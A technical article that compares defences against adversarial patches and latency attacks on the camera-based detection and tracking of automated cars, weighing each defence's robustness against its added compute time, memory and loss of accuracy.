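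SlowTrack, an attack published in 2024, exploits this build-up. The SlowTrack paper reports that the camera pipeline took 28 times as long on average and the tracking stage 454 times as long. In its driving simulations, about 95 per cent of attacked cars crashed, compared with about 30 per cent under earlier attacks. The TrackShield tests on a Jetson AGX Orin found much smaller slowdowns, of 4.5 times for the pipeline and 43 times for tracking. Even so, the average number of tracks rose from 20.5 to 1,678, and 99th-percentile latency reached 190.9 milliseconds.

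### TrackShield's three controls

Gu and colleagues developed TrackShield to defend against this kind of attack. It works inside the tracker and needs no retraining. It monitors six quantities, such as the number of tracks and the share of detections that match one, and compares each with its recent normal level. Because these are counts and ratios rather than timings, slowdowns caused by a hot chip or another busy program can't trigger the defence.

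The three controls are:

- When a frame looks unusual, TrackShield starts at most 15 new tracks, choosing the most confident detections.
- When at least three of the last five frames look unusual, it also deletes any track that meets two of three conditions: an age under three frames, fewer than two matches, or a confidence below 0.3.
- On every frame, whatever the monitor finds, it limits how many tracks and detections enter each round of matching.

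ByteTrack, the tracker in the main tests, has three rounds of matching: one for confident detections, one for weaker ones and one for tracks it has not yet confirmed. The limits come from the 99th percentile of the numbers seen on clean video, plus a margin of 1 per cent. In the main timing test, they were 24 tracks and 20 detections in the first round, 4 and 19 in the second, and 2 and 4 in the third. The tracker therefore never compares more than

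$$24 \times 20 + 4 \times 19 + 2 \times 4 = 564$$

pairs in a frame. In general, if $K_{T,s}$ and $K_{D,s}$ are the limits on tracks and detections in round $s$, the number of pairs is at most $\sum_s K_{T,s} K_{D,s}$. The proof is short, because TrackShield removes the excess before the tracker calculates any scores. The bound holds for any number of false detections, even if the monitor misses the attack.

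But the bound limits only the number of pairs in the matching, not the time it takes. It doesn't cover the detector, NMS, sorting the candidates to decide which to admit, or predicting the position of every stored track. It also doesn't limit how many tracks the tracker stores. An active track that TrackShield leaves out of the matching stays in memory and, in the version tested, never expires. With only the matching limits switched on, the number of stored tracks grew throughout the attack, so tracking time would probably have kept rising in a longer test.

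### Latency on the Jetson AGX Orin

The table gives results for one video from MOT17, a standard collection for testing trackers on pedestrians:

| Condition | Mean tracks | Mean tracking time | Pipeline P99 | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 41.4 ms | 0% |
| No attack, TrackShield | 20.5 | 4.35 ms | 42.4 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 190.9 ms | 100% |
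| Attack, no matching limits | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 94.6 ms | 100% |
| Attack, matching limits only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 58.4 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 48.8 ms | 0.7% |

The matching limits account for most of the reduction, and deleting tracks brings almost all frames under 50 milliseconds. The limit on new tracks made no difference in the full version because the matching limits already allowed at most four detections per frame to start a track.

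Without an attack, TrackShield adds about 1 millisecond, which is 33 per cent of the tracking time. But it raises the pipeline's P99 latency by only about 2 per cent and uses 1 of the 8.6 milliseconds of slack.

Only 1.2 milliseconds of slack remain during the attack, so a car that must also meet its processing deadlines under a latency attack could add almost nothing else. Even local gradient smoothing, which adds about 1.4 milliseconds on the older Xavier, might only just fit on an Orin.

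Gu and colleagues repeated the test on six more videos, and the attack worked on five of them. Across the six successful cases, including the original test, TrackShield cut tracking time by a factor of 23 to 27, but the pipeline remained 12 to 19 per cent slower than without an attack. On the video where the attack failed, it raised the average number of tracks only from 41.5 to 50.2, yet TrackShield cut that number to 4. An attack too weak to slow the tracker can apparently still make TrackShield remove real objects.

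### Tracking accuracy with TrackShield

Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) combines three kinds of error:

$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{missed objects} + \text{false objects} + \text{identity switches}}{\text{real objects}}$$

An identity switch occurs when the tracker confuses one object with another. The score is negative when the errors outnumber the real objects, and a tracker that reports nothing scores zero.

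On unattacked video, TrackShield lowered MOTA by 1.06 points, from 57.57 to 56.51 per cent. The accuracy test used different detection thresholds from the timing test and looser limits, with 37 tracks and 25 detections in the first round of matching. In both tests, Gu and colleagues set the limits using clean frames from the same video, so a car that drives from a quiet street into a crowded junction could lose more accuracy.

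When the monitor was made more sensitive, with a threshold of 4 instead of the default 6, it treated nearly every clean frame as unusual and MOTA fell to 17.43 per cent. The main cause was TrackShield's rule for deleting young tracks with few matches, which removes every new track at once whenever it is active. Exempting tracks in their first frame and relaxing the match requirement raised MOTA to 56.99 per cent at the same threshold.

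Under attack, TrackShield doesn't restore accuracy:

| Attacked video | Missed, of 12,075 real objects | False objects | MOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8,263 | 189,508 | −1,544% |
| TrackShield | 12,047 | 36 | −0.07% |

TrackShield removes nearly all the false objects, but it also loses most of the real ones that the undefended tracker could still find, so its output is about as useful as an empty list. In a separate test, the tracker had about 20 real tracks when the attack began, and only one or two tracks were left within about 130 frames. With a relaxed deletion rule, the tracker still missed more than 95 per cent of real objects.

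Gu and colleagues argue that a prompt but poor result gives the car a chance to switch to a fallback, while a stalled pipeline leaves it acting on old information. That is reasonable as long as the planner receives a warning that the tracker is under attack. Without one, it could treat an empty list from the tracker as an empty road. The monitor could supply the warning, since at its default setting it responded on 94.8 per cent of attacked frames. It also responded on 5.2 per cent of clean frames, which is about 94 a minute at 30 frames per second, so the warning should probably be issued only when the response lasts for most of a second.

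### Attacks on the work that TrackShield does not limit

The attack in these tests was designed for the undefended pipeline. An adaptive attacker can't push the matching work above the limit, but may be able to avoid the monitor or overload the steps that the limit doesn't cover. Gu and colleagues did not test either approach.

TrackShield does not reduce work done before its limits apply. In one version of BoT-SORT, that work includes running a second neural network on every detection to recognise objects by their appearance. When this tracker was tested under attack, the tracking stage took 26.65 seconds per frame without TrackShield and 10.94 seconds with it, of which the appearance network took about 10.85. A limit between the detector and the tracker, like the one in the TrackFlood tests, would also reduce the appearance network's work. The two kinds of limit can run together, but both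 rely mainly on confidence scores, so false detections with high scores can still displace real ones.

### Underload

Wang and colleagues' defence, Underload, uses adversarial training to make the detector produce fewer false boxes, without adding computation in the car. The training concentrates on the background because Wang and colleagues found that attackers can create false objects there with smaller changes to the image than on real objects.

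The defence's training depends on the computer that will run the detector. The researchers first measure how quickly the computer compares boxes and transfers data, then calculate how many boxes it can process before the deadline. They extend training to more of the image until the detector, under attack, produces fewer boxes than this limit on average. Adding another defence to the same pipeline would lower the limit and require more extensive training.

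On a Jetson Orin NX, Underload raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second, cutting the time per frame from about 77 to 23 milliseconds. These times include the detector and NMS but no tracker, and the test images came from VOC, a general photograph collection. Because the permitted number of boxes is an average, individual frames may still run late.

Accuracy drops, and the drop is much larger on BDD, a driving dataset. The table gives mAP (in per cent, at an overlap threshold of 0.5) with and without the Phantom Sponges attack.

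| Detector and images | Unattacked, ordinary training | Unattacked, Underload | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, Underload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, VOC | 73.3 | 68.9 | 7.5 | 61.3 |
| YOLOv5s, BDD | 50.7 | 34.6 | 7.6 | 25.1 |
| YOLOv8s, BDD | 53.4 | 39.3 | 3.5 | 36.5 |

On BDD, the two detectors lost 32 and 26 per cent of their accuracy on unattacked images. That is a very large loss to accept for protection against a rare attack, and far more than the 4 per cent lost with Wu and colleagues' stop-sign training. But unlike TrackShield, Underload lets the detector find many of the real objects during an attack.

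### Whether published attacks work on other systems

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, retested four published attacks on NMS and could not reproduce the slowdowns their developers had claimed. Attacks made for one YOLO model did not work on others, even in the same family. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, patterns meant to work on any image also failed on a different dataset, even when both datasets showed driving. The attacks still worked after conversion to other file formats, and one also worked on 8-bit models.

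The evidence on hardware is less direct. Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS with artificial numbers of boxes on seven platforms, then calculated whether an attack could produce enough boxes to exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. They concluded that it could not when NMS ran on a GPU. On a CPU, the result depended on how many boxes the model allows into NMS. YOLOv5 allows 25,000, enough for a delay of 2 seconds, while YOLOv8 allows 8,000, which kept the delay below half a second.

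This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' results less than it seems to. The 77 milliseconds they measured on the Orin NX would miss a 33-millisecond deadline but meet a 100-millisecond one. The retest also covered only NMS, so it provides little evidence about tracks that accumulate over many frames.

Physical attacks are harder still, because an attacker can't alter the sky or the whole road. *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier attempt with printed patches caused no measurable delay. Its own projector attack caused an average latency of 2.5 seconds, nine to ten times the effect of earlier methods under the same conditions. In simulation, it caused collisions or missed stops in 97 per cent of cases, while the earlier attacks caused none. Muller, Song and colleagues also criticise earlier attacks as impractical, and their projector attack, DetStorm, reportedly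 caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. Neither projector attack was among the four that Monteuuis and colleagues retested, so the evidence for a practical threat comes largely from the researchers who designed the attacks.

A team can measure its exposure without building an attack. With the chosen patch defence running, it can feed NMS and the tracker artificial lists of boxes, increase the number of boxes up to the software's limits, and record when the pipeline first misses its deadline. The test has to last longer than the tracker keeps lost tracks, or it will miss the build-up of tracks. It should then continue with ordinary lists to measure how long the pipeline takes to recover.

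## Choosing a defence for a given time and memory budget

A team that has measured its slack, its free memory and its exposure to latency attacks can choose a defence in three steps:

1. Discard any defence whose slowest frames miss the deadline or whose peak memory doesn't fit. Time an on-demand defence with its expensive part running.
2. Discard any defence that another option matches or beats on every measure. Having no defence counts as an option.
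3. Compare the rest on the attacks the car is likely to meet, on accuracy in ordinary driving, and on how the car drives under attack.

Timing a defence comes first because it needs little more than ordinary video. Bayer and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours to optimise a single patch, and driving tests take longer, so it makes sense to do both only for defences that could be used in the car.

### Stop-sign patches

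Wu and colleagues tested most of the main candidate defences on YOLO-small, so their results make a good worked example. The attack in this table is SysAdv, the kind of patch they also printed for the private-road test. The times assume that the undefended detector takes 14.1 milliseconds on the Xavier.

| Defence | Runtime ratio | Time per frame | mAP, unattacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
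| None | 1.0 | 14 ms | 0.562 | 72.8% |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 1.0 | 14 ms | 0.539 | 19.0% |
| Local gradient smoothing (LGS) | 1.1 | 16 ms | 0.472 | 52.1% |
| Segment-and-Complete (SAC) | 5.6 | 79 ms | 0.558 | 72.8% |
| JPEG compression | 6.7 | 94 ms | 0.537 | 75.1% |
| AdROD-I, ten detectors | 13.1 | 185 ms | 0.541 | 19.5% |
| ObjectSeeker | 96.6 | 1,362 ms | 0.557 | 65.1% |

A 100-millisecond perception deadline rules out ObjectSeeker and the ten-detector AdROD-I in the first step. JPEG meets this deadline by only 6 milliseconds on average, so its slower frames would probably miss it. A 33-millisecond deadline leaves only LGS and adversarial training.

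In the second step, the undefended detector beats JPEG on all three measures. It also beats SAC, which is slower and slightly less accurate and stops none of the attacks. Adversarial training beats LGS on all three measures. That leaves adversarial training and the undefended detector, whose only advantage over adversarial training is that its mAP is 0.023 higher.

A larger time budget wouldn't change the choice of defence for this attack. AdROD-I and adversarial training differ by half a percentage point in attack success and 0.002 in mAP, although one takes 13 times as long as the other. Wu and colleagues took 256 stop-sign images from COCO's validation set. With that many images, a success rate near 20 per cent has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the two defences are equally good here.

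### Patches on other objects

The case for AdROD-I depends on attacks that the training didn't cover. This table gives attack success rates for the other objects, with the same stop-sign training as before:

| Attack | None | LGS | SAC | Stop-sign training | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, fixed patch position | 91.3% | 64.8% | 64.4% | 61.4% | 24.7% |
| Car, free patch position | 86.8% | 66.7% | 53.4% | 50.4% | 28.8% |
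| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 56.3% | 63.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 29.8% | 12.4% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| Traffic light, flush patch | 44.3% | 16.7% | 5.7% | 23.4% | 9.6% |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9% | 35.1% | 13.1% | 48.3% | 20.2% |

On cars, AdROD-I cuts the attack success rate to roughly half or less of what remains after stop-sign training. The benefit of spending an extra 171 milliseconds per frame is therefore a more general defence. Wu and colleagues found the same benefit with semi-transparent patterns covering a whole stop sign. AdROD did better than the detector trained on solid stop-sign patches at up to 30 per cent opacity, but stronger patterns impaired every detector.

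However, a carmaker would probably also train on cars, people and traffic lights, which might close much of the gap without adding computing time in the car. Wu and colleagues trained a second detector on patched people, but they did not report one trained on several kinds of object. Without that comparison, the benefit of AdROD-I's generality is uncertain for objects that a team could include in its training set.

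SAC shows why the second step needs the full list of relevant attacks. It does nothing against SysAdv on stop signs, but for traffic lights it has the lowest attack success rates in the table, and it takes less than half as long as AdROD-I.

A long list of attacks creates a different problem, because almost every defence will beat the undefended detector on at least one of them by a small margin. JPEG does so on seven of Wu and colleagues' ten attacks, but never by more than 4.3 points. A team should decide before testing how large an improvement has to be to count. A threshold of 5 points would rule out JPEG again.

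The same step can be applied to the nine patch-removal defences that Zheng and colleagues benchmarked, using running time, accuracy on unattacked images, and mean and lowest accuracy under attack. On all four measures, SAC beats Zmask, and NutNet beats Jedi, DIFFender and LGS. LGS loses on time only because its implementation was probably slow, and a GPU version would stay on the list. It is worth checking whether the method or the code is slow before discarding a defence for its running time.

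The success rates in these tables also don't show that AdROD recovers hidden objects but doesn't remove false ones. A team worried about patterns that make a car brake unnecessarily therefore needs another defence. NutNet removed such false detections in Zheng and colleagues' tests, but its running time on a car's computer would have to be measured.

### Who ran the tests, and what a certificate adds

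Wu and colleagues developed AdROD and also ran the comparison. They used SysAdv on stop signs as their running example when choosing AdROD's settings, including the sizes of the weight corrections and shuffled blocks, but ran the rival defences in their original configurations. The 19.5 per cent in the stop-sign table was therefore measured partly on the attack used for tuning, and the results on cars and people are a fairer test.

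Zheng and colleagues' benchmark predates AdROD, so it provides no independent check on it. The benchmark does suggest that the rival defences can do better than they did on stop signs. SAC, for example, doubled the average precision of person detection under attack. Wu and colleagues' measurements may still be right, but a team should rerun the two or three best candidates itself and put equal effort into tuning each one.

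ObjectSeeker's certificate also covers patches that nobody has designed yet, so it is not directly comparable with the measured success rates in the stop-sign table, where ObjectSeeker looks like the worst choice. AdROD-I's 19.5 per cent is the success rate of one kind of patch, and an attacker who searched better could raise it.

A defence without a certificate can still perform better in tests than a certified one. When Zheng and colleagues tested one patch against the detector YOLOv3, average precision for people was 32.2 per cent with no defence, 69.2 with the certified defence ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with the uncertified NutNet. With a second patch, ObjectSeeker's result was 0.3 points lower and NutNet's was 3.4 points lower, but NutNet was still well ahead. However, neither patch was designed to defeat NutNet, and Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks can defeat it.

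It makes sense to record certified and measured robustness in separate columns and never subtract one from the other. If a safety case requires a proof, only the certified figure counts, and ObjectSeeker certifies about one object in ten when the patch is on the object. If no proof is required, ObjectSeeker's certificate is a modest addition to a defence that takes more than a second per frame.

### The 2025 tests on OpenPilot and YOLOv8

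Box-based defences such as AdROD don't fit OpenPilot's combined perception and planning network. Chen and colleagues tested defences that do fit. This table gives the average error in the estimated distance under CAP-Attack, which generates a patch on the vehicle ahead while the car is driving. A positive error means the vehicle seems farther away than it is, which could delay braking.

| Defence | Added time | Error, under 20 m | Error, 60–80 m |
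|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 29.6 m | 6.8 m |
| Median blurring | about 20 ms | 25.6 m | 2.0 m |
| Fewer colour levels | about 20 ms | 28.2 m | 0.6 m |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | about 20 ms | 4.7 m | −21.4 m |
| Diffusion repair | 1–2 s | 8.4 m | −4.1 m |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | none | 4.9 m | 0.8 m |

Adversarial training is the clear choice from this table. Randomisation is about as good at close range, but it makes distant vehicles seem 21 metres closer than they are. Diffusion repair does worse than adversarial training at both distances and takes at least a second. The 20-millisecond figure is Chen and colleagues' average for simple image processing, and a GPU version could well be faster.

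The training may make long-range estimates less accurate. With plain random noise on the image, the trained network's average error at 60 to 80 metres was −43 metres, so a vehicle 70 metres ahead would seem to be 27 metres ahead. Chen and colleagues think the training traded accuracy at long range for accuracy at close range. The figure may be a fluke, since no other average for that network exceeded 6 metres. But cameras produce noisy images at night and in rain, so a team should check long-range estimates on ordinary noisy video before using such a network. The averages are also signed, so errors in opposite directions cancel, and the individual errors can be large even when the average is small.

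The stop-sign tests with YOLOv8 showed that training against one attack can make a detector more vulnerable to another. Chen and colleagues trained one detector only on RP2, a printable sticker attack. Under FGSM, a simple attack on the digital image, its mAP was 40.8 per cent, compared with 72.7 for the undefended detector. They also tried contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar internal features for altered copies of the same image and adds no processing time per frame in the car. It raised mAP under RP2 slightly, from 89.0 per cent to between 90.2 and 93.3, depending on the training images.

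### Testing how the car drives

Shen and colleagues simulated attacks on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector and for the whole car often contradicted each other, so the third step includes driving tests.

The private-road test is a likely example. The patch had no effect over the first 8 metres, which a car at 40 km/h covers in 0.72 seconds, or about 14 frames at 20 per second. Wu and colleagues' stopping rule requires only three detections, so an undefended car using it would probably have started to brake before the patch began to work.

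The driving simulation used a more effective attack, or at least one that took effect sooner. It combined OpenCDA, an open driving system, with the CARLA simulator. A car approached a stop sign with an adversarial patch at 20 to 40 km/h, and each run ended in a safe stop before the line, a marginal stop on or slightly past it, or a missed stop. Without a patch, the car stopped safely at every speed, with or without AdROD.

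With the patch, the undefended car's performance worsened rapidly as speed increased. Wu and colleagues then weakened the patch by matching its brightness to the surroundings. At 40 km/h, the undefended car missed more than half its stops with a 60 per cent match and more than a tenth with a full match. Neither version of AdROD missed a stop in the weaker-patch tests.

They also slowed perception from 20 updates a second to as few as 5, but kept the controls updating at 20. At 20 to 30 km/h, both versions of AdROD had almost no missed or marginal stops at any perception rate. AdROD-II had pronounced trouble with slow perception only at 40 km/h, a speed at which AdROD-I still missed no stops.

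This suggests that a slow defence can be safer than a fast detector that misses the sign, but only within narrow limits. Wu and colleagues describe lowering the update rate but do not describe delaying each result. On the Xavier, AdROD-I's results would also arrive 185 milliseconds after the frame, during which a car at 40 km/h would travel another 2.1 metres. Wu and colleagues tested no speeds above 40 km/h. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h, compared with 12 from 40 km/h, so a late detection matters much more at the higher speed.

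How well a defence scores can also depend on the definition of a successful attack. In the stop-sign trials for *RACF* (2026), a framework for making automated cars more resilient, late braking counts as a failure even if the car eventually stops. This is sensible because a car that stops in the middle of a junction hasn't avoided the danger.

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LGS in simulation against patches that lead a car off its intended route. The car completed the attacker's route in 13 of 14 cases without LGS and in 9 with it. However, one of the five failed attacks had also failed without LGS, and in the other four the car followed 98 to 99 per cent of the attacker's route before drifting away, so LGS hardly changed where the car went. It also added 10.7 milliseconds per frame, over seven times the 1.4 calculated for the Xavier, so even a simple filter needs to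 be timed in the actual system.

### Whether a rare attack justifies a constant cost

Some researchers have doubted that these attacks matter much in practice. Shen and colleagues quote a 2017 paper by Lu and colleagues that claimed there was "no need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection in autonomous vehicles". They also cite an estimate by Jia and colleagues that an attack can fool the detector up to 98 per cent of the time and still not affect tracking. Defending against attacks uses time and energy on every frame and usually lowers accuracy a little. If attacks are rare enough, those small losses in ordinary driving could do more harm than the attacks.

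The counterargument is that an attack on a fleet is repeatable. Cars with the same software tend to fail in the same way, so an adversarial patch that works on one car may work on every car that passes. The attacker can also place the patch at a junction where a missed stop is especially dangerous. Shen and colleagues treat the 2017 claim as an early belief that two papers overturned the following year by demonstrating physical attacks on camera-based detection.

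Both arguments fit into one inequality. Per kilometre driven, a defence is worth having if

$$a\,(h_0 - h_d)\,L > \Delta\,L + C$$

where $a$ is the number of attacks a car meets, $h_0$ and $h_d$ are the chances that an attack causes a serious failure without and with the defence, and $L$ is the loss from one such failure. On the right, $\Delta$ is the number of extra failures that the defence causes in ordinary driving, through lower accuracy or later results, and $C$ is the cost of its hardware and energy.

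Suppose a fleet drives 100 million kilometres a year, and one patch stays for five days at a junction that 200 of its cars pass each day. That makes 1,000 encounters, or one per 100,000 kilometres. If the defence lowers the chance of a missed stop from 60 to 10 per cent, it prevents 500 missed stops. But if it also causes one equally serious failure per 200,000 kilometres of ordinary driving, it adds 500 failures. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how even a low failure rate in ordinary driving can cancel the benefit.

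Only $C$ is easy to measure. Simulations give some idea of $h_0 - h_d$ for stop signs at up to 40 km/h, but not for pedestrians or motorways. A fall in mAP does not measure $\Delta$, because a detector can lose accuracy on objects that never affect the car's driving. The attack rate $a$ is the least certain, and past driving is a poor guide to it because one successful attack could inspire copies and a good defence could discourage them. $L$ may not be constant either, since 500 failures at one junction could take a whole fleet off the road.

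The rarity argument is therefore strongest against a defence that needs extra hardware and slows every frame. It is much weaker against adversarial training, where $C$ is small and only the loss of ordinary accuracy remains to be weighed. On-demand defences save energy, but the car still needs a computer fast enough for their slowest frames, so much of the hardware cost remains.

### A larger detector or a higher frame rate

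The same computing time could also improve the undefended system, which would help on every journey. The time that AdROD-I adds on the Xavier is enough to run YOLO-small 12 more times, or to replace it with a detector that takes 13 times as long.

A higher frame rate seems the weaker use of that time. YOLO-small on the Xavier can already process more than twice as many frames as one 30-frame-per-second camera delivers. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, whether the undefended car missed a stop depended mainly on its speed and hardly on how often perception ran. More frames help when a patch randomly fails to hide the sign in some of them, but not when it hides the sign in all of them.

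Switching to a different detector is more promising than adding a defence. Zheng and colleagues optimised patches separately against each of 11 detectors. Under attack, average precision for detecting people ranged from 4.6 per cent with DDETR, a transformer-based detector, to 65.1 per cent with YOLOv7. Adding the NutNet defence raised DDETR to 66.6 per cent, only slightly above YOLOv7 with no defence. Some of the difference between detectors may come from how well the patch search suited each one, and the benchmark doesn't include their running times. The results still suggest that a team should try a few other detectors before adding a defence to its current one.

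Using a larger network is a less reliable defence on its own, because the evidence on whether larger networks are harder to attack is mixed. Wu and colleagues did not compare AdROD with a larger detector that takes the same time. A team could run that comparison itself with three systems set to the same P99 latency: the small detector with its defence, a larger detector, and the larger detector with adversarial training. If the larger detector with adversarial training resists the listed attacks about as well as the defended small one, it is probably the best choice, because it should also detect objects more accurately when there is no attack.

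### Illustration: a shuttle with a small computer

The numbers in this example and the next are assumptions, chosen to show the procedure. A shuttle on a fixed route has one front camera and a Jetson Orin Nano with 1 GB of memory free. The deadline is 100 milliseconds and the undefended pipeline's P99 latency is 80, which leaves 20 milliseconds of slack. The detector takes 20 milliseconds per frame. Wu and colleagues' ratios then give these added times, if they hold on this board:

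| Defence | Added time, worst case | Within 20 ms? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0 ms | Yes |
| LGS | 2 ms | Yes |
| AdROD-II, at most one generated detector | 25 ms | No |
| AdROD-I, two generated detectors | 59 ms | No |
| SAC | 92 ms | No |

PatchBlock is also far too slow, although it was built for this kind of computer and Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested it on the Orin Nano. Joo and colleagues' check on the network's hidden layers needs roughly 3 GB, which exceeds the memory budget.

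The natural choice is adversarial training with patches on the signs, vehicles and people that the shuttle meets on its route. Adding LGS would use little of the 20 milliseconds of slack, but it lowered mAP by 16 per cent on YOLO-small. It is worth adding only if tests on the trained detector show a gain that justifies that loss. Otherwise the slack is better kept as a margin against latency attacks, alongside a limit on the tracker's work.

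### Illustration: a car with a large computer

A car for public roads has six cameras and a computer that runs the detector in 4 milliseconds per image. The computer has 45 milliseconds to spare in each cycle and plenty of free memory. Nobody can list all the attacks the car might face, so its developers start with an adversarially trained detector and look for a second defence.

Ten-detector AdROD-I on the front camera alone would add 48 milliseconds, just over the time limit. Four generated detectors per camera add 21 milliseconds on one camera but 125 on all six. AdROD-II adds less than a millisecond to a normal cycle on six cameras, but it would add 117 if all six raised an alarm at once and each ran four detectors. Capping the total across all cameras at eight generated detectors per cycle would keep the worst case within the time limit, at about 39 milliseconds.

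The team could also run AdROD-I with four detectors continuously on the front camera and let the other five cameras share four on-demand detectors. The front camera could then recover a sign that the ordinary detector missed. But this setup uses 21 milliseconds in every cycle and 41 in the worst case, which leaves only 4 spare, and a latency attack could easily use those up. If the car mostly drives in towns, where signs and pedestrians can appear at close range, continuous protection at the front is probably worth that risk. On motorways, where objects usually come into view from further away, the shared on-demand version seems the better choice.

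Either version needs new robustness tests before the team commits to it. Wu and colleagues trained AdROD only on unattacked images, so its effect when combined with an adversarially trained detector is unknown. The team should also run a larger adversarially trained detector on the front camera within the same 45 milliseconds. If the larger detector stops nearly as many patches, it would be simpler to maintain and would have no compute-heavy mode for an attacker to trigger.
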